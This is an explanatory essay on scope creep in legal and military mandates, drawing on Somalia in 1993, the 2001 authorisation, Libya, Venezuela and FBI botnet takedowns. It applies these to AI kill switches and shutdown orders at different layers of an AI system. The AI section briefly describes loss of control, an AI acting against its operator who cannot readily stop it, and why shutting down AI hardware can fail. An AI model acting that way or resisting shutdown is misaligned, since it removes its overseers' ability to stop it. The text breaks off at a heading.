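# Scope creep in mandates to disable a target, and the limits on shutting down AI systems

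## What are a mandate, its target and scope creep?

Governments and courts sometimes order someone to disable something, such as a militia's weapons, a network of hijacked computers or, more recently, an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The scope of such orders can widen: soldiers sent to collect weapons may end up pursuing their owners, and police sent to shut down a server may end up locking the accounts of people who once wrote to its owner.

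The problem now arises with AI because lawmakers want a "kill switch", a means of stopping a dangerous system in an emergency. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Armies and police forces have faced the same uncertainties for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

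### The six parts of a mandate

A *mandate* is a grant of authority to act. Suppose a judge allows a police unit to disable a server that a criminal gang uses to control computers it has infected. The *purpose* is to stop the gang from locking its victims' files. The *trigger*, the finding or event that the unit must establish before it may use the power, is evidence that the server is sending commands to infected machines. The *target*, what the mandate allows its holder to act against, is that one server at that one address. The *permitted measures* are limited to disconnecting the server from the network. The *duration* is thirty days. The *review* takes place at the end of the thirty days, when the unit must report to the judge, who will compare what it did with what she allowed.

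Any one of the six parts can change while the others stay the same. If the purpose grows from stopping this gang to fighting cybercrime, the unit may keep the server offline after the gang has abandoned it, arguing that another criminal might rent it. The trigger loosens if the unit starts to accept an informant's tip in place of recorded traffic. In a refinery or chemical plant, a safety system halts the process automatically when its instruments detect hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives this as an example of an emergency shutdown system already in wide use. A legal trigger usually depends on a person's judgement, and people can persuade themselves that it has been met.

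The target widens when the unit disconnects a second server. Lawyers guard against this with *particularity*, the requirement that a warrant or order describe exactly what its holder may search, seize or disable. The measures widen when the unit erases the server's disks even though unplugging it would have been enough. The usual safeguard against this is a duty to choose the *least restrictive measure*, the mildest step that would remove the danger.

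The American campaign against the Islamic State is a larger case in which both the measures and the area of operations widened. President Obama announced it in 2014 as a limited air campaign. According to *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on Military.com, by 2016 around 5,000 American troops were in Iraq, conducting raids, advising Iraqi brigades and providing fire support, and the campaign had spread to Syria and across North Africa.

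Duration grows through renewal, which is why some laws contain a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Scope creep expands the other five parts of a mandate but weakens review. If a memo to the unit's own chief replaces the report to the judge, nothing more goes offline that day, but nobody outside the unit can then see the other parts expand.

### Capabilities, persons and organisations

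The target of a mandate may be a capability, a person or an organisation. A capability is something its owner can do, such as sending commands to infected machines or shelling a town. Objects like servers and mortars become targets mostly because they provide a capability.

Mandates also differ in what their holder must achieve. To disable something is to make it stop working, to capture someone is to take him into custody, and to punish someone is to impose a penalty for a past wrong. These aims are completed at different points. A unit that has to disable a server has finished once the server is off, whether or not anybody knows who rented it. If the unit has to capture the operator, it must continue until he is in custody, even if his server is already off. Punishment can go on long after all danger has passed, and it requires a finding of guilt, normally from a court that has heard the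 accused.

The two lists get mixed up because capabilities depend on people. A gang with money can rent another server within the hour, so an officer whose job is to keep the capability down has a legitimate reason to look at the man who keeps restoring it. But the evidence behind the original order concerned a machine, and it may establish very little about the man and nothing about the people who know him. *Mission Creep* (Beech, 1996) examines a military mandate that also widened, in which American troops who went to Somalia to feed the hungry ended up conducting raids to capture a faction leader.

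### An order that grows

The police unit's thirty-day order could develop as follows.

| Day | What the unit does | Its reason | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Disconnects a second server, which the gang has just rented | It does the same job as the first | Target: from one object to a capability |
| 11 | Locks the operator's laptop and his accounts with hosting companies | He would only rent a third server | Target: from a capability to a person. Measures: from disconnecting to locking |
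| 19 | Locks the accounts of six people who paid him or exchanged messages with him | They could run the servers for him | Trigger: from commands sent to infected machines to contact with a suspect. Target: from one person to a group |
| 30 | Leaves every lock in place and tells the judge about the two servers only | The operation is still running | Duration and review |
| 45 | Takes down a forum that the six associates share with several thousand other users | New gangs could form there | Purpose: from stopping one gang to preventing crime in general. Target: from a group to a meeting place |

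Each step is small and relies on the one before for its justification. Day 4 is easy to defend, because the judge would probably have agreed if the unit had asked her, and an order that lapsed whenever the gang changed its address would be nearly useless. But all the later steps depend on it. Unlike a server, a capability has no address, so from day 4 onwards the unit decides what belongs to the target, which the judge had decided herself when she signed the order.

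The purpose is the last thing to change. Until day 30, every officer could honestly have said they were doing what the judge wanted, which was to stop the gang from locking files. An observer who checked only whether the unit still served its stated purpose would have noticed nothing until the forum went down.

### Creep, escalation, overbreadth and pretext

*Scope creep* is the widening of a mandate's purpose, target or measures, in text or in practice, without a new decision to justify it. The older military term is "mission creep", which first appeared in print in 1993, in two Washington Post columns by Jim Hoagland. The second column warned of mission creep in the United Nations operation in Somalia. The New York Times began using the phrase that October, after eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu.

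The phrase "mission creep" spread before its meaning was agreed. In September 1994, the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise ‘Mission Creep’ Fear* applied it to the American intervention in Haiti and glossed it as "unconscious expansion" of the troops' role. Beech notes that it was not a term of US Army doctrine and that authors defined it in widely different ways. He defines it narrowly, requiring that operations expand beyond the original mission and produce tasks that directly conflict with the intended outcome. The police unit's first steps would not count under this definition, because they helped to stop the gang. The definition seems to treat whether anyone authorised the change and whether it did harm as one question, although an expansion can work very well and still lack authority.

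Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, examines the same pattern in databases and other technology. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each small step looks like more of the same, but at some point the system has become a different kind of thing. Koops argues that calling this "creep" both criticises the change and demands the debate that nobody held at the time. People accused of creep need a way to answer the charge, which can usually be settled by establishing what the mandate allowed, what its holder did, and who decided on the difference.

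In *openly authorised escalation*, the holder goes further than the first mandate allowed, but someone entitled to grant the wider power has considered and approved it. If the police unit had returned to the judge on day 11 with evidence against the operator, and she had extended the order to his accounts, the result for him would have been the same, but it would not have been scope creep. She might have been wrong to agree, but she would be responsible for the decision and the operator could appeal against it. The Haiti case looks more like this than the headline suggests. The US government had promised that American troops would stay out of day-to-day policing. Barely a day later, officials publicly explained a new position, and the Pentagon defended the police role as essential to success. The Islamic State campaign is harder to place. *Mission Creep* treats the gap between the first assurances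 and the later fighting as sufficient proof, but we would also need to know who approved each deployment and on what grounds.

In scope creep proper, the mandate's own holder decides to widen it, or nobody in particular does. The holder need not be acting in bad faith. A US Army field manual, quoted by HeraldNet, traces some mission creep to "well-meaning but erroneous interpretation of law or regulation", and the unit's reading of "the server" on day 4 could be an example. Creep can also occur when each expansion is formally approved. If the judge had renewed the order every month with a slightly longer list of targets and no reasons, the judge would have signed off on every lock without really making a fresh decision.

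*Overbreadth* means that a measure reaches more than its purpose requires from the moment it is issued. The holder does only what the mandate allows, so comparing the order with its purpose reveals the overbreadth, and whoever drafted the order is responsible. If a judge told the hosting company to switch off the whole building in order to stop one server, the order would be overbroad even if the company obeyed it exactly. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a possible instance from June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and because Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, the models became unavailable to everyone.

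A mandate that is too broad can also hide scope creep, because no action formally exceeds a mandate that is vague enough. If the judge had allowed "all measures necessary against the gang and its infrastructure", hardly anything the unit did before day 30 would have exceeded her order.

*Pretext* is the use of a power for a purpose other than the one stated. It is the hardest of the four to prove because the holder may stay within the mandate in every visible respect, without leaving the trail of small extensions that creep often does. Suppose the unit's chief had always wanted the forum gone because its users posted complaints about the police, and asked for the server order as a means to that end. He would have had this purpose before the judge signed the order, and hidden it from her. The test is whether he would have acted for the stated reason alone. Evidence might include earlier memos,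 or the fact that the unit left alone a comparable forum with the same criminals but no complaints about the police.

### How an AI service is put together

Disconnecting the gang's first server stopped it because it was in one place. An AI model has no single location, so a *shutdown order*, a binding instruction to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system, can mean quite different things. Much of the debate concerns *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, and a trigger called *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operator's intentions and the operator cannot readily stop it.

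A developer trains a model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are the *model weights*. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as the final mathematical parameters that encode what the system has learned. The weights are stored as files, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, and copying them leaves the original in place.

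A model's weights are stored as files, which a computer has to load and calculate with to answer a question. One running copy is an *instance*, and a company with many customers runs many instances at once from the same weights. Specialised chips do this work far better than ordinary ones. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, puts the advantage over consumer processors at tens to thousands of times.

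Large models therefore usually run in *data centres*, buildings full of such chips with the power supply and cooling they need. This gives authorities something physical to shut down, but doing so can be difficult. As Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, authorities may struggle to find the hardware running a particular system. In two recent events, on-site backup power also kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

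Customers normally don't have access to the weights. They reach the model through an *interface*, which may be a chat window or a connection that lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Because requests arrive under an account, the company can tell its customers apart and cut off some or all of one customer's access. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a customer company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). None of these steps changes the weights, and other customers can keep working.

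An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. A program passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or a payment system, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. The program may run on the customer's machines while the model runs in someone else's data centre. Each side can then stop only the part it runs, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to shut the agent down.

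The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to cut the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model, Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports. Even a clean stop does not undo the agent's earlier actions. If it has already sent a payment instruction to another system, Gulf News notes, the payment may still go through.

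Stopping one's own service is also different from stopping every copy of a model. If a developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, other people can run copies that the developer cannot reach. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore discuss kill switches at each layer of the technology. The *intervention level* is the layer at which someone stops a system. It may be the chip, the data centre, the network, the model, the account or the agent. The choice of level largely determines who else is affected. If a regulator wants to stop one customer's agent but orders the developer to withdraw the model, every other customer loses access too, while any copy outside the developer's control keeps running.

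## How does a mission to disarm become a hunt for people?

The police unit whose order grew from one server to an online forum is invented, but a real mandate in Somalia grew in similar stages over ten months. The officials who widened it left records of most of the steps.

Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991, when rebels drove out the dictator Siad Barre and then fought each other for power. A severe drought followed, gangs stole relief food, and in July 1992 the UN's envoy estimated that 1.5 million people faced imminent starvation. In December, *Security Council resolution 794 (1992)* authorised an American-led coalition to use "all necessary means" to make the country safe for relief work.

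### From guarding food to collecting weapons

That phrase could be read broadly. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, wanted the coalition to disarm every faction in Somalia, but the American commanders refused. They confined heavy weapons to marked storage areas and otherwise seized only weapons that threatened the relief convoys, according to Poole (2005) in *The Effort to Save Somalia*, a history based largely on US Joint Staff files. House-to-house searches might have kept them in Somalia indefinitely, and they thought no clan would feel safe without its guns. By the spring of 1993, Mogadishu, the capital, was calm and starvation had almost stopped. The broad wording did little harm in these months because the commanders wanted to use as little of their power as possible.

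On 26 March 1993 the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 814 (1993)*, which set up a larger UN force, UNOSOM II, to take over from the coalition and secure the whole country. Its tasks differed from the coalition's. According to the United Nations' history of the operation, they included seizing small arms from unauthorised groups, confiscating or destroying the weapons of factions that ignored the disarmament timetable, and using force against anyone who attacked UN staff. The mandate ran until 31 October 1993. The day after the vote, the leaders of fifteen Somali movements signed an agreement to hand over their weapons. The signatories included General Mohamed Farah Aidid, the most powerful warlord in the capital.

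Up to this point, the mandate had widened through openly authorised escalation. The Secretary-General had set out the tasks in a report, the Council had voted on them, and US government agencies had drafted the text. But the force was not ready when it took over on 4 May. Its headquarters had 22 percent of its planned staff, and for serious fighting the force depended on a Quick Reaction Force that remained under American command.

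### The attack of 5 June

On 5 June, Pakistani troops accompanied UN teams inspecting five weapon stores that Aidid's militia was entitled to keep. The UN had notified the militia the evening before. One store shared a site with Aidid's radio station, and Poole reports that Aidid apparently feared a raid on the transmitter. After the inspections, his militiamen ambushed a Pakistani convoy and attacked UN troops elsewhere in the city.

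The best-supported death toll is 24 Pakistanis, the figure given in Poole and in the findings of the UN's commission of inquiry, which the Los Angeles Times described the following year in *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*. A week after the deaths, the newspaper had reported 23 dead in *Raids Redefine Rules for U.N. Peacekeeping*. The United Nations' history gives 25 dead and ten missing.

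The commission concluded that Aidid's faction had organised the attacks, but it also blamed the UN for political errors that provoked them. UN officials had manoeuvred to replace Aidid as chairman of a regional political conference, the conference had collapsed, and his radio station had begun a virulent campaign against the UN. This does not excuse the ambush, but it meant that one party to a political quarrel would decide how to punish the other.

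### A resolution written in a weekend

The Council responded the next day, a Sunday. An early draft from New York named Aidid as the target. General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the White House to keep the name out, and the drafters removed it. Neither Powell nor his deputy later remembered seeing the final version. The Council met shortly after six in the evening and adopted *Resolution 837 (1993)* by fifteen votes to none.

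The resolution allowed the Secretary-General to take "all necessary measures against all those responsible for the armed attacks", including those who had publicly incited them, and to arrest them for trial and punishment. Although it no longer named Aidid, its preamble attributed the attacks to forces "apparently belonging" to his organisation, the United Somali Congress, and condemned the organisation's broadcasts. In the *Provisional Verbatim Record* of the meeting (1993), the Venezuelan ambassador names Aidid and predicts that his impunity will end. Powell's deletion therefore changed very little. A phrase such as "all those responsible" lets whoever applies it choose the person, and everybody in the room seems to have known that the UN would choose Aidid.

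The order of the paragraphs is also odd. The Council first authorised measures against the people responsible, and in the next paragraph asked the Secretary-General to investigate what had happened, with particular attention to the faction leaders. The UN, whose soldiers had just died, would therefore decide both whether the power could be used and against whom. A judge normally sees evidence against a named suspect before signing an arrest warrant.

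Officially, the Council had granted no new power. It "reaffirmed" one that the Secretary-General supposedly held under Resolution 814, and the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, described the vote the same way. This was partly true, since the force could already fight off attackers. But repelling an attack ends when the attackers withdraw, whereas arrest, trial and punishment can take years and require a court. Somalia had no working courts, and American officials had talked that weekend about holding Aidid on an Egyptian ship and trying him in Pakistan. Because the Council treated the power as an old one, it could skip the questions that a new one would have raised, such as how many troops the arrests would need and when the power would end. It asked for a report, within seven days if possible, but set no end date for the arrests.

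### One man becomes the obstacle

From 12 June, UNOSOM II attacked Aidid's weapon stores by air and on the ground and took his radio station off the air. Boutros-Ghali said the aim was to restore peace so that disarmament could continue. The Los Angeles Times described the raids as punishment. Mohammed Sahnoun, a former UN envoy who had negotiated with Aidid for six months, warned in the same article that the raids might strengthen Aidid.

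On 17 June Admiral Jonathan Howe, the UN's chief representative in Somalia, called on Aidid to surrender and ordered the force to detain him. A UN jurist had reviewed the evidence and found grounds for an arrest. The American deputy commander, Major General Thomas Montgomery, would have preferred to seize Aidid without warning, but officials decided that the law required a warrant. Howe published one and offered $25,000 for information. Aidid went into hiding, and his popularity may have grown. The warrant gave him some legal protection but also turned a broad campaign against a militia into a search for one man. Naming a target limits who may be seized, but it does not settle how much force the search justifies.

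Howe believed that capturing Aidid would make "all the difference in the world". General Joseph Hoar, who commanded American forces in the region, refused to believe that one arrest would solve Somalia's problems. He put the chance of success at one in four, based on a fifty percent chance of learning where Aidid was and then the same chance of catching him before he moved on. In July the Joint Staff recommended "marginalizing" him instead and warned that keeping special forces in Mogadishu would turn the UN's fight with Aidid into America's.

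The fighting kept giving Howe more arguments for pursuing Aidid. On 12 July the Quick Reaction Force destroyed one of Aidid's command centres and killed elders of his sub-clan. Unlike earlier attacks, this one began without loudspeaker warnings to the residents. Many of the countries with troops in the UN force, none of which had been consulted, considered the attack too provocative. Other sub-clans began to support Aidid, and by mid-July his militia was fighting UN troops almost daily. Each clash made it seem more plausible that he was the obstacle to peace in Somalia, although some of the clashes were a response to the campaign against him.

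### Task Force Ranger

On 16 August the Deputies Committee, the group of senior officials who managed the policy in Washington, agreed to continue the effort to arrest Aidid and to urge the UN to arrest his lieutenants as well. Mines killed four American soldiers on 8 August and wounded four more on the 19th. Powell had resisted sending special forces all summer, but he now told Defense Secretary Les Aspin, "We have to do something, or we are going to be nibbled to death," and dropped his opposition.

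Aspin approved a force of 440, Task Force Ranger, which arrived on 25 August. Beech writes in *Mission Creep* that Bill Clinton ordered the deployment, but Poole, who worked from the Joint Staff's files, writes that Clinton learned of it after Aspin had approved it. The task force did not answer to the UN, so the soldiers best equipped to make arrests took orders from American commanders, while the legal authority to make them lay with the Secretary-General.

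The Rangers' task was much narrower than UNOSOM II's. Officers in Mogadishu suggested that they could also patrol, lay ambushes and escort convoys, but the Joint Staff strongly opposed this. The restriction was meant to limit the American role, but it also meant that the Rangers could show results only by catching people, whereas an ordinary UN battalion could have pointed to an open road or a full food store. When Aidid proved elusive, the Rangers focused mainly on six of his lieutenants from 7 September, and two weeks later they captured one of the most prominent, Osman Ato. Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, the Joint Staff's head of plans, wanted the hunt to continue aggressively without "personalizing" the conflict, but did not explain how to do this.

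Meanwhile, on 11 September, the Deputies Committee in Washington moved towards a political settlement but kept the arrests going. On 27 September government spokesmen announced that the aim was now to isolate Aidid rather than capture him. Nobody sent the commanders new orders, and Joint Staff officers did not think the policy had changed, because they saw military pressure as part of isolating him.

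On 3 October the task force stormed a building in Mogadishu and took 24 prisoners. Militiamen then shot down two helicopters and surrounded the troops who had gone to the first crash site. The last of the Rangers reached safety the next morning. Eighteen Americans and two Malaysians from the relief column died, and the Somalis claimed 312 dead of their own. The United Nations still records that the raid "succeeded in apprehending 24 suspects". According to Beech, Clinton later told the parents of three of the dead that he had been dumbfounded, asking "what in the world were we doing conducting a raid" when the government should have been seeking a diplomatic solution.

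### The hunt ends

Clinton announced on 7 October that American troops would leave by 31 March 1994. On 16 November the Security Council set up a commission of inquiry with *Resolution 885 (1993)*, more than five months after it had authorised the arrest of whoever the culprits were. UNOSOM II suspended arrests until the commission had reported. The commission later judged that Clinton's announcement had left the UN little choice but to abandon the hunt.

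The UN had freed all but eight of its detainees by the end of November. Poole notes that senior officials at White House meetings did not know why it was still holding those men. The last of them left custody in January, after an independent jurist had reviewed their cases. Aidid had by then travelled to peace talks in Ethiopia on a US Army aircraft. On 4 February 1994 the Council adopted Resolution 897, which revised the mandate, in the UN's summary, "to exclude the use of coercive methods".

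### Was it scope creep?

The UN had a serious defence against critics who thought the operation was neglecting relief in favour of war. In a report on 17 August 1993, Boutros-Ghali acknowledged the feeling that UNOSOM was "deviating from its primary task", but argued that nobody could reasonably expect it to fulfil the rest of its mandate unless the factions disarmed. *UNOSOM objectives affirmed, despite continuing violence*, an article on the Council's debate that September, quotes the report.

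Several facts support this. The Council had ordered disarmament in March, well before the ambush, and Aidid had agreed to it. Eleven Somali parties condemned the attack and supported Resolution 837. American officials also feared that the coalition would fall apart if the UN did not respond to the killing of 24 of its soldiers. But disarmament may not have been feasible. Powell considered the region an arms market where Somalis could replace seized weapons the next day. The commission of inquiry called the mandate "too pretentious in relation to the instruments and to the will to implement it". A year later, Boutros-Ghali himself took a different view, declaring in a report quoted in *UN peace-keepers to withdraw by end of March 1995* that "the international community cannot impose peace".

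His defence explains the move from relief to disarmament, which the Council had authorised anyway, but it does much less to justify the move from disarmament to a manhunt. Howe would have replied that no one could collect the militia's weapons while its leader was free to order ambushes. That may be right, but it is a prediction about one man's importance, and Hoar and the Joint Staff rejected it despite having access to much the same information.

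Poole concludes that whether Hoar's complaint of "mission creep" was justified depended on how the mission was being defined at the time, and by whom. Most steps, though, had a clear decision-maker. The Council voted for disarmament and for the arrest of those responsible for the attacks of 5 June, and Aspin approved the Rangers. These expansions were authorised, though some were hasty. Scope creep is easier to see in how the arrest power was used. By October the Rangers were seizing aides whom they suspected of involvement in the June attacks or in later ones. Many of the later attacks had happened because of the hunt, so the hunt was adding to the people the Rangers sought to arrest.

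An attack on the people enforcing the mandate made the matter urgent. Officials then began to treat a difficult negotiating partner as the obstacle to the whole mission, and the mandate's open wording allowed them to pursue him without asking the Council again. The new force could do little except capture people, so captures became the measure of success, and there was no deadline for stopping. These mechanisms need not all occur together.

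### The 2001 authorisation and "associated forces"

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. The White House had asked for a power to pre-empt any future terrorism, and Congress refused. It limited the authority to the nations, organisations or persons that the president "determines" planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. Like Resolution 837, the authorisation defines its targets by their responsibility for one attack, names nobody, and lets the holder of the power decide who qualifies.

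The 2001 authorisation does not contain the phrase "associated forces", which government lawyers used to extend it to groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight. In a 2012 speech Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, defined an associated force as an organised armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was a co-belligerent against the United States or its coalition partners. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because a country at war may normally fight its enemy's allies too, but it drops the link to 11 September that Congress had insisted on. In 2016 the Obama administration applied the authorisation to the whole of al-Shabaab, a Somali group that took shape several years after the attacks. The administration had already applied it to the Islamic State on the theory that the group had once been al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, although the group had since broken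 with al-Qaeda and was fighting it.

This is a clearer example of scope creep than Somalia. The executive interpreted the target to include one group after another, without first asking Congress for a new decision. Its defenders can cite some later consent, because Congress wrote "associated forces" into a detention law in December 2011 and kept funding the operations. As in Mogadishu, an attack started the process, but the mandate's open wording and lack of an end date explain most of the later growth.

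### Libya in 2011

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes with five abstentions. The resolution authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Seven months later NATO aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as he fled, and rebels caught and killed him.

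In 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians in Libya had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change". Air strikes had secured Benghazi within about a day, and the committee criticised the British government for not pausing then to try a political approach. The Foreign Office replied that Britain had stayed within the UN mandate throughout. It is hard to separate protecting civilians from defeating the man who commands the army threatening them, and the Security Council had not defined the boundary.

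Gaddafi's role in the argument resembles Aidid's. In April 2011 Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove him by force, but added that it was "impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power". Unlike in Aidid's case, there had been no massacre of troops to avenge, and no special unit was sent to arrest him. A broad protective purpose and an adversary who seemed to block it were apparently enough to turn the mission's focus to him.

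The evidence the committee published fits scope creep better than the pretext for regime change that some critics suspect. Those critics can point out that Obama said two weeks before the vote that Gaddafi must leave, and that the committee quoted an American adviser who listed a larger share of Libyan oil among France's motives. But wanting a ruler gone is different from planning to remove him by force, and on 28 March Obama said that widening the military mission to regime change would be a mistake.

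### Drug boats and the seizure of Nicolás Maduro

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Further strikes had killed more than a hundred people by the end of the year. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would allow it to treat their members as enemy fighters. Many legal scholars disputed that smuggling can amount to armed conflict. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to stand trial.

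Officially, the raid rested on a different authority from the one claimed for the boats. A federal indictment from 2020 accused Maduro of conspiring to commit narco-terrorism, and the Justice Department's lawyers treated the operation as military support for an arrest. The American ambassador defended it at the UN Security Council as law enforcement. If this is right, there was no scope creep, because a separate authority with its own target covered the seizure. That authority is weak outside the United States, however, because an American indictment gives no legal power to act in Venezuela, and the UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Council's approval.

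The sequence also differs from Somalia's, because the US interest in Maduro came before the campaign against the boats. The US government had raised its reward for his arrest to $50 million in August 2025, before the first strike on a boat. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told Vanity Fair that Donald Trump wanted to "keep on blowing boats up until Maduro cries uncle". Soon after the raid, Trump said that the United States would run Venezuela for a time and that American oil companies would go in.

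A month before the raid, Trump had also pardoned the defendant in a comparable case, Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras whom a jury in the same New York court had convicted of conspiring to import cocaine. The administration may still have wanted to stop drugs or try Maduro, but the evidence makes it hard to believe that it would have acted as it did for those reasons alone. The case therefore looks more like pretext than scope creep.

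### Deadlines, votes and money

The mandates differed in what happened if nobody did anything.

| Mandate | End date | What it took to end it | What lawmakers or the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNOSOM II | 31 October 1993 | Nothing. It lapsed unless the Council renewed it | The Council renewed it to 18 November, then to 31 May 1994 with a full review by 1 February |
| 2001 authorisation | None | An act of Congress, which the president could veto | Congress repealed the Iraq authorisations of 1991 and 2002 in December 2025 but left this one in force |
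| Resolution 1973 on Libya | None | A new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto | The Council ended the authority to use force on 31 October 2011, eleven days after Gaddafi's death |
| Operations against Venezuela | None, and no authorisation from Congress | A measure from both houses, which the president could veto | Both houses rejected such measures in late 2025. The Senate advanced one by 52 votes to 47 on 8 January 2026 and set it aside by 51 to 50 six days later |

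Russia and China abstained on Resolution 1973 and later complained about how NATO was using it. They could not withdraw it, because Britain, France and the United States were doing the bombing and held vetoes. If the resolution had included an expiry date, those three states would have needed Russian and Chinese consent to continue.

UNOSOM II's mandate had an expiry date, but it applied to the whole operation and came too late, four weeks after the battle in Mogadishu. If the Council had limited the arrest power to ninety days, that power would have lapsed on 4 September unless the Council extended it. The Council might well have done so, since it unanimously endorsed UNOSOM's objectives on 22 September. But someone would have had to explain why Aidid was still free and what losses the attempt to catch him was causing. The mandatory review that the Council ordered in November led to a narrower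 mandate within three months.

No one in Washington had to make that case until the autumn. Poole finds that between November 1992 and October 1993 the officials managing the policy mostly discussed short-term tactics. On 29 September the Senate passed a non-binding resolution asking Clinton to obtain Congress's authorisation by 15 November, but the battle four days later made it moot.

Congress then used the defence appropriations act of November 1993 to bar spending on American military operations in Somalia after 31 March 1994, unless the president asked for more time and Congress agreed. Clinton had already chosen that date for the withdrawal, but now he could not postpone it without a vote in Congress.

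Lawmakers are often unwilling to restrict funding for an operation while it is under way. On 24 June 2011 the House of Representatives refused to authorise American participation in the Libyan campaign, but it also rejected a bill to restrict the campaign's funding. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities after sixty days, with a possible extension of thirty. The Obama administration continued the air campaign, maintaining that it did not amount to "hostilities".

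A spending deadline can end a deployment that lasts for months, but it would not have stopped the raid on Caracas, which was over within hours. The Senate twice rejected limits on the campaign in the autumn of 2025. When it voted again, Maduro had been in American custody for five days.

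## How have courts limited operations that disable software?

The Security Council let the UN decide who was responsible for the ambush in Mogadishu and then arrest them. American police, by contrast, normally have to describe software to a judge before disabling it on other people's computers, sometimes down to the name of a single file. The FBI's removals of malicious software have mostly stayed within such descriptions. A 2014 seizure by Microsoft and the sanctions on a program called Tornado Cash went much further, for different reasons.

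### Why a takedown reaches innocent people's computers

A *botnet* is a network of computers that criminals or spies control remotely through malicious software, or *malware*. The computers belong to ordinary people and companies, who usually don't know about the malware. The KV Botnet, for example, consisted of routers in homes and small offices, according to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*.

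The infected machines in a botnet contact a *command-and-control server* for instructions. If the police disconnect that server, the malware stays on every machine, and someone else could control it by taking over the server's address. The police can also use the botnet's own channel to reach the infected machines. FBI agent Blair Newman's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* explains that in the operation against a botnet called Emotet, a foreign police force replaced a file on one of the botnet's servers with its own. Infected computers then downloaded the police file. Like the hackers, the police were changing files on strangers' computers without permission, and in the United States they need a warrant for that.

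### From one unknown computer to thousands

In 2013 the US government asked Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Houston, for a warrant to secretly install software on a computer that someone had used to break into a Texan's e-mail and bank accounts. Nobody knew where the computer was, though Courthouse News reported that its internet address pointed to a foreign country. Smith (2013) refused in *In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown*, because Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal search warrants, largely confined him to property in his own district. He also found that the application lacked particularity, because the government had not explained how the software would reach the suspect's computer without infecting anyone else's.

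An amendment to Rule 41 that took effect in December 2016 lets a judge authorise a remote search outside the district in two situations, which the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) describes. The first is when somebody has used technology to conceal where the data is. The second, which suits botnet cases, is when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. A single judge can then issue one warrant for all of them.

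The duty to inform owners is also looser for remote searches. An officer who searches a house must hand over a copy of the warrant or leave it there. For a remote search, the U.S. Courts (2015) draft requires only reasonable efforts to reach the owner.

Senator Ron Wyden, who tried to block the amendment, objected that one warrant could now cover a vast number of computers, most of them belonging to victims of the crime. The Justice Department replied that the amendment only settled which judge could hear an application and left the constitutional requirements alone. That is correct, but particularity is much more important when a warrant covers a botnet, because a vague description could expose thousands of computer owners instead of one.

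### The Exchange web shells

In early 2021 hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state used flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail software, to break into servers running it. They left behind *web shells*, small scripts that let them return and send commands. Other hackers soon exploited the same flaws, and the attacks may have compromised 60,000 or more Microsoft customers worldwide. Many American owners removed the shells after public warnings, but hundreds of shells remained at the end of March.

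The FBI's application, published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), asked only for permission to open each shell with a password, copy it as evidence and delete it by sending a command through it. An attachment listed the shells by web address and file path. The warrant did not allow agents to copy anything else on the servers or change how the servers worked. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code.

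The exact number of servers is blacked out in the court papers. The Justice Department (2021) said only that the operation had removed shells from "hundreds" of computers. It added that the FBI had neither repaired the flaws that let the hackers in nor looked for other malware. An owner who ignored the FBI's notice could have been hacked again within days.

A broader warrant to make the servers safe would have helped the owners more than this narrow one, but agents would have had to search each server and alter software that a business relied on. The FBI could test one delete command in advance, though it could hardly have tested a full repair for hundreds of servers that different companies had set up in different ways.

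### Nine warrants against PlugX

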